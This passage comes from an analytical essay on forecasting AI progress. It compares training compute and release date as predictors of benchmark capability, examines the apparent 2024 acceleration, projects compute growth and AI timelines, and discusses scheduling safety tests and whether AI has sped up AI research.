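| Frontier only | Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Frontier only | Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Frontier only | Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Compute was clearly a better index than release date across all models. Developers release large and small models at the same time, so the date doesn't distinguish them. The result is consistent with the regression by Mertens and colleagues, in which compute explained 32% of the variation in scores and the release period about 7%.

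Among frontier models, the release date was about as good as compute in the direct method and better in the other two. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that this is because the release date reflects both growing compute and improving algorithms. A model's compute does not reflect the quality of its training methods, which matters little when the models range from very small to very large but more when all of them are near the frontier.

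But the difference between 8.2 and 10.5 points is weak evidence that dates predict better than compute. Only a few of the 38 models were at the frontier, and some test periods lasted just two months. The two columns also probably cover different models, because Pimpale and colleagues put a model on the compute frontier if no model with less compute scored higher, and on the date frontier if no earlier model did. A small, efficient model can therefore be on the compute frontier without ever setting a record. The figure of 19.7 may reflect the Elo ratings more than compute.

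For frontier models, straight-line fits against compute and against date each explained more than 91% of the variation in both Elo and PC-1. One would expect this from two quantities that rose together, as happened in most of the technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied.

### Scatter that neither index explains

Scores can differ even when training compute and date are the same. In tests by Pimpale and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools. The best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. The 29-point gap comes from the software around the model and the computing power used while answering.

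Further training can also make models with the same pre-training compute score differently. Zhang and colleagues point to Benchmaxx, a model built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, where the next-best model with the same base scored 36%, and 48% on MATH Lvl 5, where the next-best scored 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but they note that isolated results like this can come from leaked test questions or training that suits only one benchmark.

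Frontier models from the same period can look closely matched. In late 2025, the ten most capable models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* were within about 0.2 units of one another, or about 5 ECI points, which is a little over four months of progress at the rate the paper gives. This is partly due to selection, because a list of the ten best models leaves out weaker ones released at the same time. Picking ten models by compute would not guarantee similar scores. A fair comparison of scatter would have to choose models without regard to capability, and the 809-model regression comes closer to doing that.

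### The break in 2024

A steadier index should also remove changes in the speed of progress that come from changes in compute growth. The acceleration of 2024 is the clearest chance to test this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes fitting two connected straight lines to the capability of frontier models, without fixing in advance where they meet. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year.

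The paper also cites a finding by METR researchers that the time horizon's doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated a smaller speed-up in time horizons, the 40% mentioned in the first section. Benchmark scores and time horizons are not independent evidence of a break, because models with high scores also tend to have long time horizons.

In a third comparison, Epoch AI reports that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. This compares two kinds of model, not two periods.

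If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, dividing each rate by 2.32 converts it into a gain per doubling:

| Measure | Slower rate | Faster rate | Gain per doubling, slower | Gain per doubling, faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stitched capability scale | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 0.15 units | 0.30 units |
| ECI | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Time horizon | Doubles in 7 months | Doubles in 4 months | 67% longer | 145% longer |

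The break is just as large per doubling as per year. Dividing two different rates by the same number can't make them equal.

The break would disappear only if compute growth had accelerated by the same factor as capability, whose slope rose 1.95-fold on the stitched scale. If compute grew fivefold a year before April 2024, it would have had to grow about 23-fold a year afterwards. If it grew fivefold a year after the break, it would have had to grow only 2.3-fold a year before it, which is unlikely because Epoch AI estimates that compute grew fourfold to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch AI's current figure of fivefold a year is an average since 2020, so it doesn't show whether the rate changed in 2024, but a jump to 23-fold would have been easy to notice.

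The break may not be real. *Rosetta Stone* set a twofold rise in slope as its threshold for detecting an acceleration, and 1.95 falls just short. The paper also tested its method on simulated data in which progress never accelerated. The method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. The paper recommends using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

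The break is also more credible because Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures of capability, and because reasoning models are a plausible cause. Every model that set a record on the stitched scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, but the data include too few frontier models to date the break to the month.

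The researchers also extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that the resulting forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year. A forecaster who used compute would have made a similar mistake, because the earlier relation between compute and capability did not include the effect of reasoning.

Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists estimates suggesting that early reasoning models needed about a tenth as much compute for the same results on GPQA and mathematics. This one-time saving is equivalent to 3.3 doublings of compute, which would add 8 or 9 ECI points at the 2.4 to 2.8 points per doubling found in Meta's model families. Two years at 14 points a year produce 16 points more than two years at 6. If the saving on those tests applies to the whole index, the first reasoning models could therefore explain about half of the extra gain. The rest would have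 to come from later improvements or additional compute.

A break also makes forecasts less certain, because only the data since the break describe the current trend. Under the formula for forecasts by date, a two-year forecast from two years of data has a typical error 22% larger than one from six years of data. The same increase in error applies to a forecast by compute if the slope of the trend against compute has changed too.

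### A year with little growth in compute

Even the conversion to 6 points per doubling assumes that training compute kept growing fivefold. Ho's essay casts doubt on this with the remark, quoted in the first section, that capabilities had improved over the past year with little growth in training compute.

If Ho is right, that year's fluctuation in compute growth could help us tell which index is steadier. Suppose, purely for illustration since Ho gives no figure, that frontier compute grew only 1.5-fold, or 0.58 doublings. A rule of 6 points per doubling would predict a gain of 3.5 ECI points, the mixed rule 8.8, and the trend by date 14. Epoch AI describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year, so the forecast by date would have been the most accurate. Those 14 points would amount to 24 points per doubling, four times the usual rate. If compute fell, as it probably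 did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the gain per doubling would be negative.

According to Lafond and colleagues, Funk and Magee also found that other technologies can improve considerably without much new production. Research can continue while production stands still, and AI developers can likewise improve their data and algorithms without a larger training run.

A defender of the compute index could reply that compute did grow, but in places that the estimates leave out. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. Public figures for it are so scarce that Ho considers it impossible to work out a reliable growth trend. For the rule of 6 points per doubling to hold in a year with a 14-point gain, total training compute would have to grow fivefold. If pre-training stayed the same, post-training would have to make up the whole difference:

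| Post-training at the start, as a share of pre-training | Post-training at the end | Required growth in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 times pre-training | About 400-fold |
| 30% | 5.5 times pre-training | About 18-fold |

These increases are possible in principle. If compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold every four months, the pace Epoch AI has cited, the 400-fold increase would take a little over ten months and the 18-fold increase about five. By the end, however, developers would be using several times as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. A developer could make such a shift once, while post-training still uses little compute, but after that total compute could grow only as fast as the budget for chips.

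The reply also explains too little, because it would leave the rate at 6 points per doubling, the faster rate from after the break. Total training compute would have to grow more than fortyfold in a year to bring the rate back to the earlier 2.6 points. No public evidence suggests growth that fast.

Compute used for other models may account for another part of the gain. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, one of its reasoning models, from GPT-4.5. If so, a figure for o3's own training compute would leave out much of the computation that contributed to its abilities. He considers better data the more likely explanation for the year's progress, though.

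Uncounted compute therefore probably explains only part of the rise. Ho's observation is hard to check, since he made it in an opinion essay and developers have not published the necessary figures. In this period, the date has tracked the progress of frontier models better than training compute has, though a single unusual year can't show that this will continue.

### When the figures become available

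A model's release date is public the day it comes out, while compute figures for closed models arrive late, if at all, and are often rough. Pimpale and colleagues chose release date for their forecasts partly because developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

Errors in compute estimates can be large enough to hide the trend. Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, or 1.6 doublings. At 6 points per doubling, that is almost 10 ECI points, or eight months of progress at the recent rate. A "speculative" estimate may be wrong by five doublings, which is 30 points, or more than two years of progress. Such errors tend to flatten the fitted slope of capability against compute, and they make differences between individual models hard to interpret.

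Release dates have a smaller problem, which is that a company can finish a model and hold it back for months, so the date doesn't always show when the capability existed. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024 but released it early the next year. On the recent trend, a five-month delay corresponds to about 6 ECI points.

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates to predict that by January 2026, AI agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with simple software and 87% with the best available. Their central date for a score of 90% was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That interval spans almost two years, even though the release dates behind it are exact. The method also assumed that a perfect score was possible. OpenAI's later audit suggests a ceiling nearer 84% if models can't honestly solve the faulty problems it found, so a missed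 forecast could reflect errors in the benchmark as much as errors in the trend.

Inside an AI company, the compute figure comes before the date, because a developer chooses the compute for a training run before it starts, when the release date may still be undecided. The developer also knows how much of the training recipe has changed since the last run, which outsiders usually have to guess. It has a scaling curve from its own smaller models months before any point appears on the public trend by date.

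## Forecasting when compute growth changes

Anyone outside the company who wants a forecast in years has to project compute first and then convert capability back into dates. The extra work is worthwhile when compute growth is about to change.

### From compute to dates

A basic forecast takes five steps:

1. Project how many times training compute will double each year.
2. Multiply the doublings by the gain per doubling at a fixed recipe.
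3. Add the yearly gain from better algorithms and data.
4. Count the years until the total reaches the target, which gives a date.
5. Repeat with other plausible inputs to get a range of dates.

A target 20 ECI points above today's frontier is as far ahead of it as GPT-5 is of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, it will reach that target in 17 months. Meta's model families gained an average of 2.8 points per doubling of training compute. At that rate, fivefold annual compute growth, or 2.32 doublings a year, accounts for 6.5 of the 14 points, and better recipes account for the other 7.5. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year and recipes keep improving at the same pace, compute adds only 3.7 points, the frontier gains 11.2 points a year, and the target is 21 months away. If recipe improvement slows in the same proportion as compute growth, the frontier gains 8 points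 a year and the target is 30 months away.

The fifth step is easy to get wrong. The gain per doubling ranged from 2.0 to 3.3 points across Meta's model families. Varying it independently of the recipe gain produces forecasts of 9.0 to 13.7 points a year after the slowdown. But the gains from compute and recipes must add up to the 14 points already observed, so a lower gain per doubling implies a higher recipe gain. This constraint narrows the range to 10.7 to 12.0 points. The larger uncertainty is whether recipes would keep improving at the old pace.

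### Why algorithms might slow down with compute

The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a reason to expect that they would not. It has two equations. The first makes the time horizon H a function of effective compute:

H = F(A × C)

As before, C is training compute and A is the efficiency multiplier. The second equation, which comes from the economics of research, describes how A grows:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

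E is experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much additional experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. As algorithms improve, A^β rises, so a developer needs ever more experimental compute to keep improving them at the same rate. In the long run, the logarithm of A grows λ/β times as fast as the logarithm of E.

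Putting this into the first equation gives

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

where γ is the return to compute at a fixed recipe, which they estimated at 0.454 from two model families. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving one halves the other. Because growth is logarithmic, halving a fivefold yearly rise means a rise of √5, or 2.2-fold.

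The proportional result also depends on γ staying constant. Whitfill and colleagues derive this assumption from 2019 to 2025 data, when horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, but they acknowledge that it may not hold later.

Algorithmic progress would slow gradually. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of months, and somewhat longer during a slowdown. If λ is 1, the equation gives a half-life close to the doubling time of experimental compute, which is 5 months when compute grows fivefold a year and 9 months when it grows 2.5-fold.

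### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

To apply the model, Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute for 2018–2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They extended the series to 2030 with the company's spending forecasts, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate, and that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep rising at its historical pace. In this projection, compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows.

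The slowdown moves the forecast date for one-month tasks at a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033, as mentioned in the first section. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

The delays grow if returns to compute diminish. Under the curved relation that fitted the model families slightly better, one-week tasks at 50% reliability are delayed by seven years instead of two. But the forecast uses the average pace of horizon growth since 2018. If the faster growth since 2024 continued until 2028, AI systems would pass more of the milestones before compute growth slowed, and the delays would be shorter.

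A developer could also reduce the slowdown by shifting compute from experiments to its final training run. Suppose total research compute grows 2.5-fold in a year while the final run's share rises from 10% to 20%. Training compute then grows fivefold, and experimental compute 2.2-fold. If λ/β is 0.95, a value the researchers take from an earlier estimate for OpenAI, the horizon grows about a third faster than the proportional rule predicts. A developer that starts at 10% can double the share only three times.

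### Can AI labour replace compute?

The second equation contains experimental compute but no researchers. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before such a feedback loop begins.

They also tried adding human researchers, giving labour a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continues while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out. The difference is small mainly because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, this version implies that horizons double every 7.6 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019–2025 but much slower than the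 recent pace.

AI labour could grow far faster than staff. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use had recently been doubling about every month. Spending on agents is a poor measure of the research they complete. But if the effective research workforce, including both people and agents, grew tenfold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only 30% under the same formula. However, agents also run on chips, so a chip shortage would hold back AI labour too.

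The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, covers the feedback in more detail by separating coding from research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can partly replace compute. In the median case, each doubling of research speed from taste alone takes 20% longer than the last, so the feedback fades. In 38% of simulations, though, the doublings get faster. Many of the inputs are intuitive guesses, but 38% is too large for a forecaster to treat a compute bottleneck as settled. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* gives a different reason for doubt, that millions of virtual researchers may not be able to divide the work efficiently.

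The historical data can't settle the dispute. Compute and research staff grew together, so the record would look much the same if people had been the bottleneck. The derivation also depends on steady growth in horizons, and that growth wasn't steady through 2025 if the acceleration of 2024 was real.

The year when capabilities rose with little growth in training compute is another awkward case. Whitfill's model partly accounts for it, because OpenAI's spending on experiments kept rising and experiments improve algorithms. But if training compute stands still while experimental compute grows at its usual rate, the equation with λ/β = 0.95 predicts about half the usual progress, whereas the ECI frontier kept rising at its usual pace.

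### A slowdown worked through

The dispute matters in practice when compute growth slows. Suppose horizons double every 4 months while compute grows fivefold a year, and compute growth then drops to 2.5-fold a year.

If algorithmic progress slows with compute, all of the horizon's growth shrinks by the ratio of the two growth rates:

ln 2.5 / ln 5 = 0.57

4 / 0.57 = 7.0 months per doubling

If algorithmic progress keeps its own pace, only compute's part shrinks. The split estimated from Meta's families gave 0.27 capability units a year from compute and 0.30 from recipes. Compute's part falls to 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.15, so the total falls from 0.57 to 0.45:

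4 × 0.57 / 0.45 = 5.0 months per doubling

Suppose the horizon is 16 hours when the slowdown begins and the milestone is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours.

| Scenario | Months per doubling | Growth in horizon over two years | Months until one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4.0 | 64-fold | 14 |
| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 5.0 | 27-fold | 17 |
| Both slow | 7.0 | 11-fold | 24 |

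The split between compute and recipes is uncertain, but it affects the doubling time less than the choice between the last two rows does. The doubling time in the middle row would be 4.7 months if compute accounted for a third of progress and 5.5 months if it accounted for 63%, both well short of 7 months.

The two slowdown scenarios may also occur in sequence. In Whitfill's model, algorithmic progress slows gradually, so the doubling time would start near 5 months and rise towards 7. A mild slowdown in the first half-year therefore wouldn't show that algorithmic progress was unaffected.

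### Is compute growth slowing?

The worked example uses 2.5-fold annual growth because the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown at that rate since 2024, according to Epoch AI. This growth may be slowing too, but Epoch AI says the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next chips, called Rubin. There is also evidence against a slowdown. By Epoch AI's count, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

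The leading developers have grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates OpenAI's computing capacity from the electrical power of its data centres:

| End of year | Power, in gigawatts | Equivalent number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1.7 million |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The two companies can't outgrow the world total for long, because together they used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of that year. If they started from 20% and both growth rates held, they would use about 80% within five years. After that, their capacity could grow only about as fast as the world total, so quadrupling each year would require chip production to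 speed up.

Speeding up compute growth would be expensive. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, so spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year for new capacity to grow fourfold. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate the whole economy dramatically. The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, which, combined with better chips, gives 2.5-fold growth in new capacity, the same as the current rate. Even this spending may strain their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

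Construction time and investor caution could also slow growth. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that each increase in scale takes longer to build than the last, and that investors want to see returns from one generation of models before they pay for a much larger one.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
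| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. The essay estimated that this would delay a trillion-dollar cluster for OpenAI from about 2030 to 2035. It also gave reasons why the delay might be shorter. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and investors might commit money earlier if benchmarks predicted economic returns better.

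So far, spending has run ahead of the essay's baseline, which assumed that OpenAI's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year before any delay. The company's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is triple the previous year's. OpenAI also forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, power would grow 2.5-fold a year. With chips improving as they did from 2023 to 2025, computing capacity would grow about 3.4-fold a year, compared with fourfold before.

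Plans for individual data centres show a similar slowdown. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expected xAI's Colossus 2 to set a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and its list of planned sites shows no new record until October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028, which works out to a doubling every ten months from July 2026. Developers may announce other sites before then, or miss these dates.

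Suppliers still expect large increases. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a financing arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year. The doubling Broadcom predicts for 2027 would be a very large increase in dollars but a slower rate of growth.

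A reasonable projection is therefore that the leading developers' compute will grow three- to fourfold a year through 2027, and that growth will then slow towards the industry's rate. Training runs could grow faster for another year or so if developers devote more of their chips to them. Plans for 2028 and beyond depend on revenue that the companies have yet to earn.

### Effective compute in a timelines model

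The AI Futures Project builds such projections into its forecasts. It predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give it up. The model projects training compute, experimental compute and research staff, then calculates software improvements from experiments and labour. The predicted date is when effective compute reaches the level that an Automated Coder requires. As AI systems improve, they also add to the research labour, which speeds up further software improvements.

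When the group revised its model in December 2025, projecting slower growth in compute and staff moved the forecast date for the comparable coding milestone back by about a year. Including experimental compute as a separate input moved it back by roughly another year.

The required level of effective compute is harder to estimate. The original version extended METR's time horizons, so its forecast depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of effective compute or less than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

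In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the level. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The group prefers the other, which uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put uplift at 2 and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. That part would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the level in the spring of 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, reaching 20 would take 44 months.

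All three methods gave similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But the methods aren't independent, since the same people chose the parameters and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The inputs to that projection dated from the previous December. The forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government limits.

The August version displays capability as ECI, which it treats as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. This is the mixed rule from the first section, except that the yearly part depends on the pace of research. The group calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught". The August version also adds a simulation of the leading developer's training run, because a new algorithm improves a model only once compute is used to train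 one with it. This addition lowers the forecast chance of a very sudden acceleration.

### Scheduling safety tests

Developers can also use effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) called for new tests after every twofold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set the interval at fourfold, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for sixfold. All three companies have since revised these documents, so the intervals may not match current rules.

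If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the central estimate from Meta's model families, effective compute grows 30-fold a year at the current rate of compute growth and 15-fold after a slowdown. The intervals then work out as follows:

| Increase in effective compute | Gain in ECI points | Months, with compute growing 5-fold a year | Months, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
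| 2-fold | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 4-fold | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 6-fold | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

Scheduling tests by growth in effective compute puts them closer together when progress is fast. Raw compute would be a poor substitute because it takes about ten months to grow fourfold, and by then effective compute would have grown almost 19-fold.

The weakness is that someone has to estimate the efficiency gain. If training recipes improved 20-fold a year instead of threefold, a fourfold interval would last 3.6 months instead of 6.1. A developer can measure its own gains with small training runs, but outsiders would struggle to check those measurements. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because it can improve a model greatly while adding little to total compute. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early frameworks partly covered this by also calling for tests every three months to catch improvements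 from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

### Has AI sped up AI research?

Faster progress could mean that AI systems have begun to accelerate AI research, or that developers bought more chips. Anthropic has used a twofold acceleration attributable to AI as a threshold for concern. Testing whether AI has met that threshold requires accounting for every other cause of a change in speed.

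With the split used above, progress runs at 0.57 capability units a year. For better recipes alone to double that to 1.14, their contribution would have to nearly triple, from 0.30 to 0.87. If compute growth rose from fivefold to tenfold a year, progress would speed up by about 20% with no help from AI. Slower compute growth can also hide a real effect of AI. If AI doubled the pace of recipe improvement while compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, total progress would rise by only about a third.

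Subtracting the effect of training compute isn't enough to isolate the contribution of AI systems doing research, because extra experimental compute, new staff and one-off discoveries also improve recipes. The slope of the stitched capability scale rose 1.95-fold in 2024, just short of a twofold test, but reasoning models are a more plausible cause than AI systems doing research.

Surveys of engineers measure AI's contribution more directly. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic employees' estimates of their coding speed-up rose from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. The group thinks these estimates are probably too high. The two surveys also differ, since the first figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. METR's study found a speed-up of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, although METR believes that people who expected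 AI to help were less likely to take part.

Making engineers faster speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor. If labour has a weight of 0.67, as in Whitfill's extended model, and λ is taken as 1 for simplicity, a fourfold increase in all research labour would at first make algorithms improve 4^0.67, or 2.5, times as fast. Total progress would be 1.8 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated a 1.7-fold increase in the productivity of AI research labour as a whole. That would speed up total progress by only about 20%, roughly as much as the jump to tenfold compute growth. Doubling the rate of progress would require research labour to become about five times as productive. Unless productivity kept rising, the speedup would fade as new ideas became harder to find.
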